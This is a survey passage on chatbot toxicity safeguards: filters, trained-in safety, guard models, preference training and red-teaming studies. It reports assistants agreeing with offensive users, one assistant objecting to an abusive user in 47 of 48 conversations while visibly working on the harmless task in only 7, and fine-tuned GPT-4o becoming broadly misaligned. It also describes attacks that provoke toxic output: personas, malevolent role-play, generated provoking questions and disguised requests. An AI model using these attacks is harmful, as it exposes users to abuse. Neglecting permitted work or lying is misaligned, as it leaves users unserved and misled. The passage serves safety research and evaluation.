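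Current assistants still handle abuse in very different ways. Guey and colleagues scripted conversations in which a user with a harmless task became increasingly abusive. At the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro broke off 24 of 48 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol broke off 15. Claude Fable 5 broke off none, but it objected to the user's behaviour in 47 and visibly worked on the task in only 7. Grok 4.5 kept working on the task in 44. The researchers did not measure which approach users prefer or which reduces abuse, so these results don't show which approach is better.

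### A filter can be removed

Xu and colleagues found that filters worked better than safety trained into the chatbot, but they also described the drawbacks of filters. Running a second model takes more computing power. If a company publishes its chatbot, people who download it can leave the filter out, whereas trained-in safety is part of the chatbot itself. But developers can replace a separate filter without retraining the chatbot, which is useful because slurs and methods of attack change.

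Later fine-tuning can also weaken safety trained into a chatbot. In one of Meta's experiments with a smaller model, a classifier flagged 0.05% of replies after pre-training with non sequiturs. Fine-tuning on ordinary, polite conversations raised this to 13.2%. Adding many non sequiturs to the fine-tuning data as well brought it down to 0.2%. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it for another purpose may not know this is necessary, and could weaken the protection by accident.

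### Google's combination of both methods

Google did not choose between the two approaches for LaMDA, a chatbot with up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a single model that both writes and checks replies. It produces several candidates and estimates how likely each is to be unsafe. The program drops those that fall short of a safety threshold, then ranks the rest by this formula:

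score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's own estimate of the probability that a human rater would give the reply that label. Checking a candidate takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply, and only has to process the name of the quality and predict a rating. Dropping one candidate and sending another also avoids the abrupt change of subject that made Meta's filter so noticeable.

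To teach LaMDA to recognise unsafe replies, Google collected 8,000 conversations in which crowd workers chatted with it normally, raised sensitive topics or tried to provoke unsafe replies. Google then used the model's ratings to select 800,000 turns of good dialogue from a sample of 2.5 million and fine-tuned LaMDA on them. The fine-tuned chatbot produced fewer unsafe replies for the filter to catch.

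On 1,458 provocative turns held back from training, the model with the filter and fine-tuning was clearly safer than the model without them, but still far less safe than replies written by crowd workers. Without fine-tuning, making the model larger did little for safety. Thoppilan and colleagues tested the filter and the fine-tuning together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Because they also combined many kinds of harm into one safety score, the improvement for toxicity alone is unknown.

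The tests had limits too. Most of the adversarial testers found common problems with LaMDA but not rare ones, and Google wrote its safety rules for the United States. Thoppilan and colleagues present their approach as one that later products could follow, but warn that it doesn't make a chatbot completely reliable.

### What happened when Meta's filter met the public

Meta had used baked-in safety in BlenderBot 2. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta switched to a separate classifier for the next version because the 2020 comparison had found it safer without making the chatbot less engaging. Meta trained the classifier on Wikipedia comments and on messages from the Build it Break it Fix it and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue datasets, and added a keyword list as a second check. Both checks ran on the user's messages and on the chatbot's draft replies. If either flagged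 a message, the chatbot suggested a random new topic. It had separate prepared messages for subjects such as self-harm and COVID-19, where changing the subject could be dangerous.

Before releasing BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, Meta attracted some early users with a small advertising campaign. These users marked 0.16% of the largest version's replies as rude or inappropriate (about 15 of 9,197) and 0.04% of a smaller version's (about 6 of 15,088). The rates are low partly because users seldom report anything.

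Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, provide a better estimate. They analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months after the release and had crowd workers judge a sample of the messages. Users had marked 0.1% of the chatbot's replies as inappropriate, but the crowd workers put the figure at 1.1%. Their rate was 0.59% in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones, defined as those in which the filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. At 1.1%, about 30,000 of the 2.76 million replies in the data would be inappropriate.

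The users' reports were unreliable as well as incomplete. Of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate, the crowd workers rated 45.8% as good. A company that judged its safeguards by such reports would miss most failures and waste much of its effort on false alarms.

These rates are not comparable with the 3.4% from the 2020 test. Many messages were harmless, even in the adversarial conversations, whereas in the test paid workers were trying to cause a failure in every conversation. The chatbot was also a different, much larger model.

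The classifier's unsafe F1 fell from 80.5 in the laboratory, on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, to 51.4 on messages from the public. This comparison is biased against the classifier, because the system had already missed any unsafe reply that reached a user. After the team added labelled messages from the deployment to the training data, the score rose to 98.4.

Xu and colleagues' 2023 paper describes the retrained classifier's performance on the older datasets as similar. But its F1 score for unsafe messages fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on the messages in Build it Break it Fix it that workers had written to fool a classifier. Training on real conversations made the filter better suited to ordinary users but, on this test, less able to catch disguised abuse. A developer who retrains a filter therefore needs to repeat the old tests as well as run the new one.

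### A second attempt at baked-in safety

The same team used the public conversations to improve the safety trained into a three-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. They first trained it to give a single canned reply in unsafe situations. The share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations rose from 59.8% to 99.4%, but the chatbot also began giving the canned reply in harmless conversations. The share of its replies automatically rated as good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%.

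The team then varied the wording and had each reply name something from the user's last message, so that the chatbot would connect the reply with the subject that prompted it. This raised the quality rating to 87.7%. Finally, they added examples of canned replies in safe conversations and trained the model to make those replies less probable in such conversations. The quality rating returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations were rated safe.

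By these figures, baked-in safety no longer has a drawback, but the safety ratings came from the same classifier the team had used to pick out unsafe training examples. The chatbot may have learned to avoid what that classifier flags without becoming as safe as the scores suggest. In the 2020 comparison, which used human judges, baked-in safety looked much weaker.

Meta also retrained the full-sized chatbot on the public conversations, using a related method that discourages replies rated as bad, and released it as BlenderBot 3x. Users marked 0.07% of its replies as inappropriate, compared with 0.15% for the old model with the same new filter. The comparison covered only 957 conversations, so the difference is only a few replies. Although safety training looked promising, Meta still ran a separate classifier on its deployed chatbots to catch unsafe replies that training had not prevented.

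## Testing a finished chatbot with hostile users and with other models

A developer can test a chatbot before release by sending it difficult messages and checking the replies. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* describes three failures to look for, and *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) provides quick tests for two of them. Red-teaming takes longer, because people or other language models try to make the chatbot misbehave.

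### Three failures to look for

A chatbot can start offensive talk itself. Dinan and colleagues call this the instigator effect, and their best-known example is Tay.

A chatbot can also agree with an offensive user or fail to object, which the 2021 paper calls the yea-sayer effect. When someone told Zo, Tay's successor, that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied "Heck women :(". The paper also names this failure after ELIZA, an early chatbot that turned users' statements back on them without understanding them.

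SafetyKit's definition of the impostor effect covers chatbots that let users mistake them for humans and chatbots that give dangerous advice in an emergency or on a medical question. In one study, a participant told Apple's assistant Siri about taking the opioid OxyContin and asked how many drinks were safe that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., which the participant took to mean that drinking was fine until then. The researchers judged that this mistake could have been fatal.

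Cleaner training text helps mainly with the first of these failures.

### What SafetyKit found

To test for the instigator effect, Dinan and colleagues sent five systems 180 messages from each of four sources: polite conversations between crowd workers, Twitter, openly offensive messages from Build it Break it Fix it, and the hostile dialogues that Meta had used to compare safeguards for BlenderBot. A word list, a safety classifier and Perspective checked every reply. The table gives the share of replies that at least one of the three flagged. Kuki is a chatbot that runs mostly on hand-written rules.

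| System | Polite chat | Tweets | Offensive messages | Hostile dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 90 million parameters | 1.1% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 19.4% |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | 2.8% | 15.0% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| DialoGPT | 8.9% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Kuki | 6.1% | 9.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |

Four of the five systems appear to do better on the hostile dialogues than on openly offensive messages. Dinan and colleagues suggest that either the attacks were too subtle for some chatbots to understand, or the replies were offensive in ways the tools missed. Meta's earlier results favour the second explanation, because human judges had rated 47% of DialoGPT's replies to the same dialogues unsafe, while the three tools together flagged 19%. The model settings may have differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

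The tools also did poorly when Dinan and colleagues checked them against 500 labelled messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The reported percentages imply that 217 of the messages were unsafe. The word list caught 15, Perspective 75 and the safety classifier 107, so even the best tool missed about half. The tools also rarely agreed. When DialoGPT answered the offensive messages, 44% of its replies were flagged by at least one tool, but none were flagged by all three.

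When all three flagged a reply from Kuki, the chatbot had often repeated some or all of the user's message. This was Tay's most notorious weakness, and Kuki still had it even though it had won the Loebner Prize, a competition for human-like conversation, five times.

SafetyKit has no test for dangerous advice. The right answer depends on the emergency and on who is asking, so Dinan and colleagues recommend a separate component that detects emergencies and sends a reply written by experts. They acknowledge that their tests cover only English, that the data comes mostly from US crowd workers, and that the word list includes terms gay people use for themselves. They give no overall score, to discourage developers from optimising for one, and they warn that good results are not enough to justify a release.

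### Whether chatbots agree with offensive users

To measure the yea-sayer effect, Dinan and colleagues built 510 insulting statements by combining 17 social groups, 10 negative adjectives and 3 sentence patterns. They tried four ways of detecting agreement in the replies, which gave very different results. For DialoGPT, 76% of replies counted as agreement when the test was positive sentiment, 72% when it was a safety classifier that also read the user's message, 22% when it was a classifier trained to recognise agreement, and 4% when it was the absence of a negation.

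Much of the confusion came from a phrase DialoGPT had learned from Reddit. More than half its replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and then agreed with the insult. The negation test counted these replies as disagreement because they contained "don't".

Three of the researchers labelled 75 replies by hand. The safety classifier correlated best with their labels, at 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the agreement classifier. Looking for negations was useless. The researchers also found that agreement was the wrong thing to measure, because a reply such as "I'm not sure what you mean by that" does not agree with a racist statement but may still be a poor answer to it.

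In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied agreement in real conversations. Their dataset, ToxiChat, contains 2,000 Reddit threads, each with an added reply from DialoGPT and another from GPT-3. Five crowd workers labelled each thread, marking which comments were offensive and which agreed with an earlier one. A label counted if at least two workers chose it. Because the team deliberately included many offensive threads, the dataset can't be used to estimate how common offensive comments are on Reddit.

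People agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Baheti and colleagues think that Reddit users tend to answer an offensive comment only if they share its view. If so, Reddit training data contains mostly sympathetic answers to such comments, and a model trained on it learns to give similar answers to every user.

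GPT-3 gave 389 offensive replies in the 2,000 threads and DialoGPT gave 179. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data.

Baheti and colleagues then tried to fix DialoGPT by fine-tuning it on Reddit replies that their classifiers rated as inoffensive and neutral. On 250 offensive threads, human judges found that replies agreeing with the last comment fell from 21.2% to 17.2% and offensive replies fell from 26.0% to 18.4%, which the paper reports as reductions of 19% and 29%. The drop in agreement amounts to ten replies and could be chance.

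Fine-tuning DialoGPT only for inoffensive replies seems to have made it agree with offensive comments more often. By the classifiers' count, its offensive replies fell by nearly half, but agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Human judges found a similar pattern in BlenderBot, which Meta had fine-tuned on polite conversations. It would rank first in a test of offensive wording alone, because it gave the fewest offensive replies of the models they rated (13.6%), but it also agreed most often (26.0%).

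These figures also depend heavily on who judges the replies. Crowd workers had labelled about 91% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment as offensive. In the later test, BlenderBot's share of offensive replies was so far below its agreement rate that the judges must have considered nearly half of its agreeing replies inoffensive.

### Toxic answers to harmless questions

Chatbots also give toxic replies to harmless messages. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens by sending two public chatbots posts from 4chan's politics board and four Reddit forums, a million from each source. They scored both the posts and the replies with Perspective, using a threshold of 0.5.

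The smallest BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 8.4% of the 4chan posts. Of these replies, 62% followed posts that Perspective rated harmless, partly because harmless posts were more common. Toxic posts were still more likely to get a toxic reply (11.3%) than harmless ones (7.3%). When the posts came from a Reddit forum about films, under 1% of all replies were toxic. The harmless 4chan posts that drew toxic replies were often questions, and many concerned race, gender or politics.

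Si and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the harmless posts that had drawn toxic replies, so that it would write similar ones. They tested the questions it wrote on three chatbots that had not been used in the training. The table shows the share of all exchanges in which a harmless message got a toxic reply.

| Messages sent | BlenderBot, 360 million parameters | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | DialoGPT |
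|---|---|---|---|
| Polite chat | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Hostile messages by crowd workers | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Generated questions | 3.3% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Generated questions, best version | 4.0% | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Generated questions, with a safety filter | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

The comparison is unfair to the crowd workers, whose messages look far less effective than the generated questions. The measure ignores toxic replies to toxic messages, and many of the workers' messages were toxic. Si and colleagues also sent each message on its own, although the workers had written them as part of a conversation.

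The safety filter was the most effective of three defences, but it sometimes leaves harmless questions without a proper answer. Fine-tuning the larger BlenderBot on conversations in which people respond well to criticism lowered its rate from 6.7% to 2.8%, with less damage to ordinary conversation.

All these rates rely on Perspective. When three of the researchers labelled 950 of the messages and replies, they agreed with only 53% of Perspective's toxic labels and found that it had missed 36% of what they considered toxic. False alarms raise the measured rate and misses lower it, so the errors partly cancel out. If Perspective had the same error rates among the replies alone as in this mixed sample, the true rates would be about five-sixths of those reported, but nearly half the replies it flagged as toxic would be false alarms.

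Si and colleagues also gave the three chatbots prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The chatbots gave toxic replies to the harmless prompts at most 0.23% of the time. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed most of the toxic replies that the generated questions triggered.

### One language model testing another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a one-line instruction to list questions to ask someone, with no examples. It wrote half a million questions, which they put to a chatbot built from the same model. A classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive, although only 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves.

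To find failures faster, they trained the questioner by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The reward for each question was

reward = −log(1 − r)

where r is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. An estimate of 0.5 earns 0.7 and an estimate of 0.99 earns 4.6, so the questioner gains most from questions that produce clear failures. It could therefore end up asking the same successful question over and over. To prevent this, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its original way of writing.

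With a weak penalty, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions shared one word. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those people had written for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The chatbot was the same throughout, so its failure rate varied from 3.7% to 40% because of the questions it was asked.

People and models found different problems. About 36% of the human questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% of the generated ones. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. Perez and colleagues could also trace some failures to the training text. One joke about dyslexic people occurred there 546 times, and a developer could delete it before training the next model.

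An automated test depends on the accuracy of its classifier. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) also rewards the questioner for trying something new. None of the human participants in that study got a reply that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, while the automated method found many. But one of its published successes is a seemingly harmless reply explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans, which the classifier scored at 0.99. Perez and colleagues recommend that people check the failures a classifier finds. This removes false alarms but does not catch offensive replies that the classifier missed.

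### Human attackers and larger models

Ganguli and colleagues used their 38,961 human attacks to test whether larger models and safety training make an assistant harder to provoke into harmful replies. They tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions. The plain version had one example conversation in its prompt, and the second had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The third generated 16 replies and offered the attacker the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. They trained the fourth by reinforcement learning to produce replies that the same scoring model rated favourably.

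Attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation and considered about 35% of their attacks successful. The version that chose from 16 replies was the hardest to provoke at every model size, though often because it gave evasive answers. The prompt with 14 examples made no clear difference. This surprised the team because the same prompt had worked well in earlier tests with fixed questions, which are evidently an easier test than attackers who can change tactics.

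Ganguli and colleagues' best-known finding is that assistants trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other versions did not. The evidence that the larger assistants were safer is weak, because the trend appeared in a scoring model's ratings, while the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The assistants had been trained to score well on that same model, and larger ones may simply have been better at it.

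The attackers' ratings also have problems. When three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement on how successful each attack had been was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common aims, but attacks that sought advice on lying or cheating succeeded relatively more often.

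Even this many attacks left a serious gap in the published data, which contains no attacks that ask the assistant to play a malevolent character. Anthropic's own staff found that the assistant trained by reinforcement learning would produce hateful text when asked to do this. Some workers, who were paid by the task, repeatedly used one template with different words filled in, which enlarged the dataset without testing anything new.

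### Tests that last several messages

Perez and colleagues also had their questioner hold conversations of up to eight messages with the chatbot. When the questioner was trying to provoke it, the chatbot's replies became more offensive as the conversation went on. The chance of an offensive reply rose with the number it had already given, so they advise developers to end such conversations early. Part of this pattern may arise because conversations with several offensive replies are probably about worse subjects to begin with, so the next reply would be risky even if the earlier ones had been harmless.

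Most red-teaming still consists of single messages. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who do this work, 19 of whom focused on single-message tests. *FERRET* (2026), which presents an automated attacker that can hold a conversation, cites evidence that splitting the same request over several messages can greatly change how often it succeeds. Longer tests often can't adapt to the model's replies because, according to *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), the existing benchmarks use conversations fixed in advance.

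The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran the largest recent test for hateful content. ADL (2026) reports that people and AI models graded more than 25,000 chats with six assistants, across 37 categories. Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* gives the scores as 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* reports that Grok had particular trouble keeping track of context over several messages.

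The ADL scored how well assistants recognise and argue against antisemitic and extremist content. An assistant that declines to discuss a conspiracy theory could therefore score badly without writing anything hateful. The ADL chose the categories, which include criticism of Zionism that other groups might classify differently. The chats took place from August to October 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

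Results in English may not hold in other languages. In later ADL tests (The Jerusalem Post, *ADL*), every chatbot was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English.

Direct questions can also miss prejudice that a model has learned not to state openly. Gal Gutman of Ben-Gurion University and Michael Gilad of Tel Aviv University therefore tested chatbots indirectly, according to IsraelInfo's *Израильские учёные нашли у нейросетей старые антисемитские стереотипы* (2026). They began by having ChatGPT-4 Turbo invent names for 252 Jewish and non-Jewish Americans. Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, reports that popular chatbots described Jewish people as more privileged and dominant than others, and as less warm. A toxicity classifier would probably pass such descriptions because they don't have to contain insults.

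### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 300 test messages and finds no offensive reply. If the chatbot fails with probability p on each message, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A chatbot that fails once in every 100 messages would therefore pass the test about one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not rates below that. For any number of trials n without a failure, the highest rate that remains possible is

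p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures per million replies at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Rates that small are realistic. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), a model gave toxic output for 0.6% of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A developer would need about 500 such prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Prompts made of random words from the prompts that drew the most toxic output raised the rate to 2.3%, which is why red teams search for weak points instead of sampling messages at random.

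The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. SafetyKit's best tool caught 49% of unsafe messages. If the developer's grader is no better, 300 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of 2%.

Similar questions provide less evidence than the same number of different ones. If the 300 messages are 30 questions with ten wordings each, and the chatbot treats all ten alike, the developer has effectively run 30 trials, and the highest possible rate is 9.5%. Most chatbots fall between treating all ten wordings alike and treating each as a separate question. When Dinan and colleagues varied the wording of their insulting statements, the sentiment of the larger BlenderBot's replies stayed the same across all three versions 46% of the time.

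The result also applies only to messages like those in the test. Si and colleagues found that the larger BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 0.7% of polite messages and 10.6% of the best generated questions. The chatbot's true failure rate depends on what people send, so neither figure measures it. Likewise, a pass rate in a system card, the report that an AI company publishes with a new model, means little unless the card also gives the number and source of the test messages, the length of the conversations and the accuracy of the grader.

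Attackers can also keep trying. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one offensive reply. As Perez and colleagues point out, developers can test the chatbot before attackers do. They can also run far more tests than an outsider with limited access. But after training the chatbot on the failures they found, they need new questions, because it may have learned only the answers to the old ones.

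## Preference training and guard models, and how later changes weaken them

Most general chatbots released since 2022 have learned to avoid toxic replies through preference training, which makes a model more likely to give replies that people, or another model, rate as better. Many developers also run a guard model alongside the chatbot, as in Meta's two-stage systems. Both methods work fairly well, but test results apply only to the version tested, because a new persona, an edited prompt or further training can undo the improvement.

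### Preference training step by step

OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. In the first, about 40 contractors wrote requests and good answers to them, and also answered a smaller number of requests from OpenAI's customers. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples.

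In the second step, models wrote several replies to each of 33,000 prompts and the contractors ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number, r. Training adjusts the reward model until this formula predicts the contractors' choices as well as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If reply A scores 2 points more than reply B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%.

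In the third step, the chatbot answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

r(reply) − β × log(P_new(reply) / P_old(reply))

The second term penalises replies that the new model gives much more often than the model from the first step did. Without it, the chatbot could start producing odd text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

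This procedure does not target toxicity specifically, and the gain was modest. On RealToxicityPrompts, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, it did no better than GPT-3, according to both Perspective and human raters. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because OpenAI had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

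Later models did better without such a request. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found a toxicity probability of around 1% on harmless prompts, compared with 48% for GPT-2 in the original study. The two studies used different prompt samples and versions of Perspective, but these differences are too small to explain the gap. A hostile system prompt could still make the newer models produce toxic text.

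### Rules for DeepMind's Sparrow

A rater who picks the better of two replies gives no reason, so the reward model must infer what was wrong with the other one. DeepMind divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats, for Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had each rater try to make the chatbot break one specific rule and then judge whether it had. They trained a second kind of reward model on these judgements and added its average score over the rules to the ordinary preference score. Sparrow also generated eight candidate replies each time and used the reward models to select one.

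Raters got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations. That figure is an average, and training did not reduce violations of the rules most relevant to toxicity, which prohibit insults, stereotypes and microaggressions (small, often unintended slights). Glaese and colleagues suggest several causes. They had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being, and many of the people who compared replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have chosen replies that broke them. Sparrow also searched the web for evidence and sometimes found pages that supported a stereotype.

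Specific rules helped raters find failures, because raters told to look for any kind of harm overlooked some kinds. But a list of rules is never complete. In 566 conversations where raters looked for harm in general, at least 19 revealed a problem that no rule covered, though all of these concerned misinformation or hazardous information.

### Training on written principles

Sparrow's developers needed people to judge every rule. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in late 2022, a language model does most of this work. The model drafts a reply, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten replies. A model then chooses which of two replies fits a principle better, and the developer trains the reward model on these choices instead of human rankings. Fewer people have to read abuse, and the developer can change a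 principle without hiring new raters. However, if the judging model misses coded insults, the chatbot won't learn to avoid them.

More recently, researchers have tried to shape a model's whole character. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes character training, in which developers curate demonstrations of how the model should and should not behave. It also describes persona vectors, patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to a trait. Researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait, then use it to monitor or suppress the trait while the model runs, without retraining it.

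### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Developers can also apply written rules after training by giving them to a guard model. The model receives a policy that lists and defines the forbidden categories, along with the message to be judged and usually the conversation before it. It outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and some models also name the category.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe several guard models in *TRACE*. Llama Guard uses a predefined list of categories, while NVIDIA's NemotronGuard also accepts categories defined by the developer. ShieldGemma covers only sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment.

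Because a guard model is a language model, it assigns a probability to each possible verdict. A developer can turn these into a score and choose a cut-off:

score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

Changing the policy takes a few minutes, whereas changing what an older classifier detects requires new labelled data. But small changes to the instructions can have unexpected effects. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators and recorded whether each mainly over-flagged or mainly missed harmful text. Rewording the instructions preserved this tendency in 11 of 12 tests, but swapping the letters that stood for the two answers reversed it in four.

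### How often guard models are wrong

Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on English and Chinese prompts and on other models' replies to them. About 57% of the prompts and 45% of the replies were unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 73 for detecting unsafe prompts and 62 for unsafe replies.

| Guard model | Unsafe F1 on prompts | Unsafe F1 on replies |
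|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion parameters | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard, 8 billion | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 88.4 | 83.6 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 86.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 73.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 60.5 | 57.9 |

Some of the best-known guard models did only slightly better than flagging everything would, and some did worse. This is partly because the test covers nine kinds of risk, several of them outside ShieldGemma's policy. A developer concerned only with hate and harassment might get better results from ShieldGemma than its score implies. YuFeng-XGuard's top score may also be inflated, because the unsafe prompts come from the S-Eval dataset, and several people who created S-Eval also helped build YuFeng-XGuard. Three language models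 supplied most of the labels, and people checked only the difficult cases.

Even YuFeng-XGuard missed 10.6% of the unsafe replies and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. When attackers disguised their requests, its F1 on replies dropped to 35.

Hu compared four guard models on a different set of texts, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average (32.9%). To choose between models that make different kinds of mistakes, Hu uses this formula:

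cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of messages that are harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When harmful messages are rare, false alarms outweigh misses unless λ is very large. If 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies were unsafe, a filter with YuFeng-XGuard's error rates would block 89 of them, along with about 1,460 harmless replies.

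False alarms are less common in ordinary conversations than in benchmarks. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a new family of guard models, reports that they blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text messages from real traffic and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless replies. On two sets of harmless questions chosen because they look dangerous, they blocked 6% to 15% of messages. The developers tested their own models, but they found similar rates for competitors' models on real replies. Even the lower rates would be noticeable. If a filter blocks 4% of harmless messages, each independently, a user who sends 20 has a 56% chance of having at least one blocked.

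F1 doesn't show how often a model flags harmless messages. *ExpGuard* (2026) therefore recommends fixing this false-alarm rate at 1% or 5% and reporting the share of unsafe messages the model still catches. Its model caught 86.2% of unsafe prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, on a test its developers built for fields such as finance and medicine. This measure is more useful than F1 to a developer who has decided how many harmless messages the filter may block.

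### What a persona does to a trained chatbot

InstructGPT's results suggested that preference training makes a model more responsive to its system prompt. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, tested how far this goes by giving ChatGPT 90 personas. The system prompt told it to speak exactly like a certain person, and a user message then asked it to say something bad about a country, religion, profession or other subject. The researchers asked each question five times and kept the highest Perspective score. They also measured how often ChatGPT answered requests for toxic remarks, and had it continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

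| Persona | Toxicity when asked for something bad | Toxic requests answered | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 55% | 0.15 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |

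The harmless personas are more worrying for developers than "a bad person", whose toxicity is unsurprising. Asking ChatGPT to be "a normal person" nearly tripled the share of toxic requests it answered, and personas of businesspeople quadrupled it, although neither instruction mentioned giving offence. Personas based on real people had a much smaller effect when nobody asked for an insult, so a developer who tests a new persona only with friendly messages could easily miss the problem.

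ChatGPT has changed a lot since March 2023, so these results no longer apply to it. Perspective also tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, which may have inflated some scores. The refusal rates do not depend on Perspective, and they changed even more than the toxicity scores.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Changing a model's weights (its parameters) can have even less predictable results. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained on secure code did not do this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

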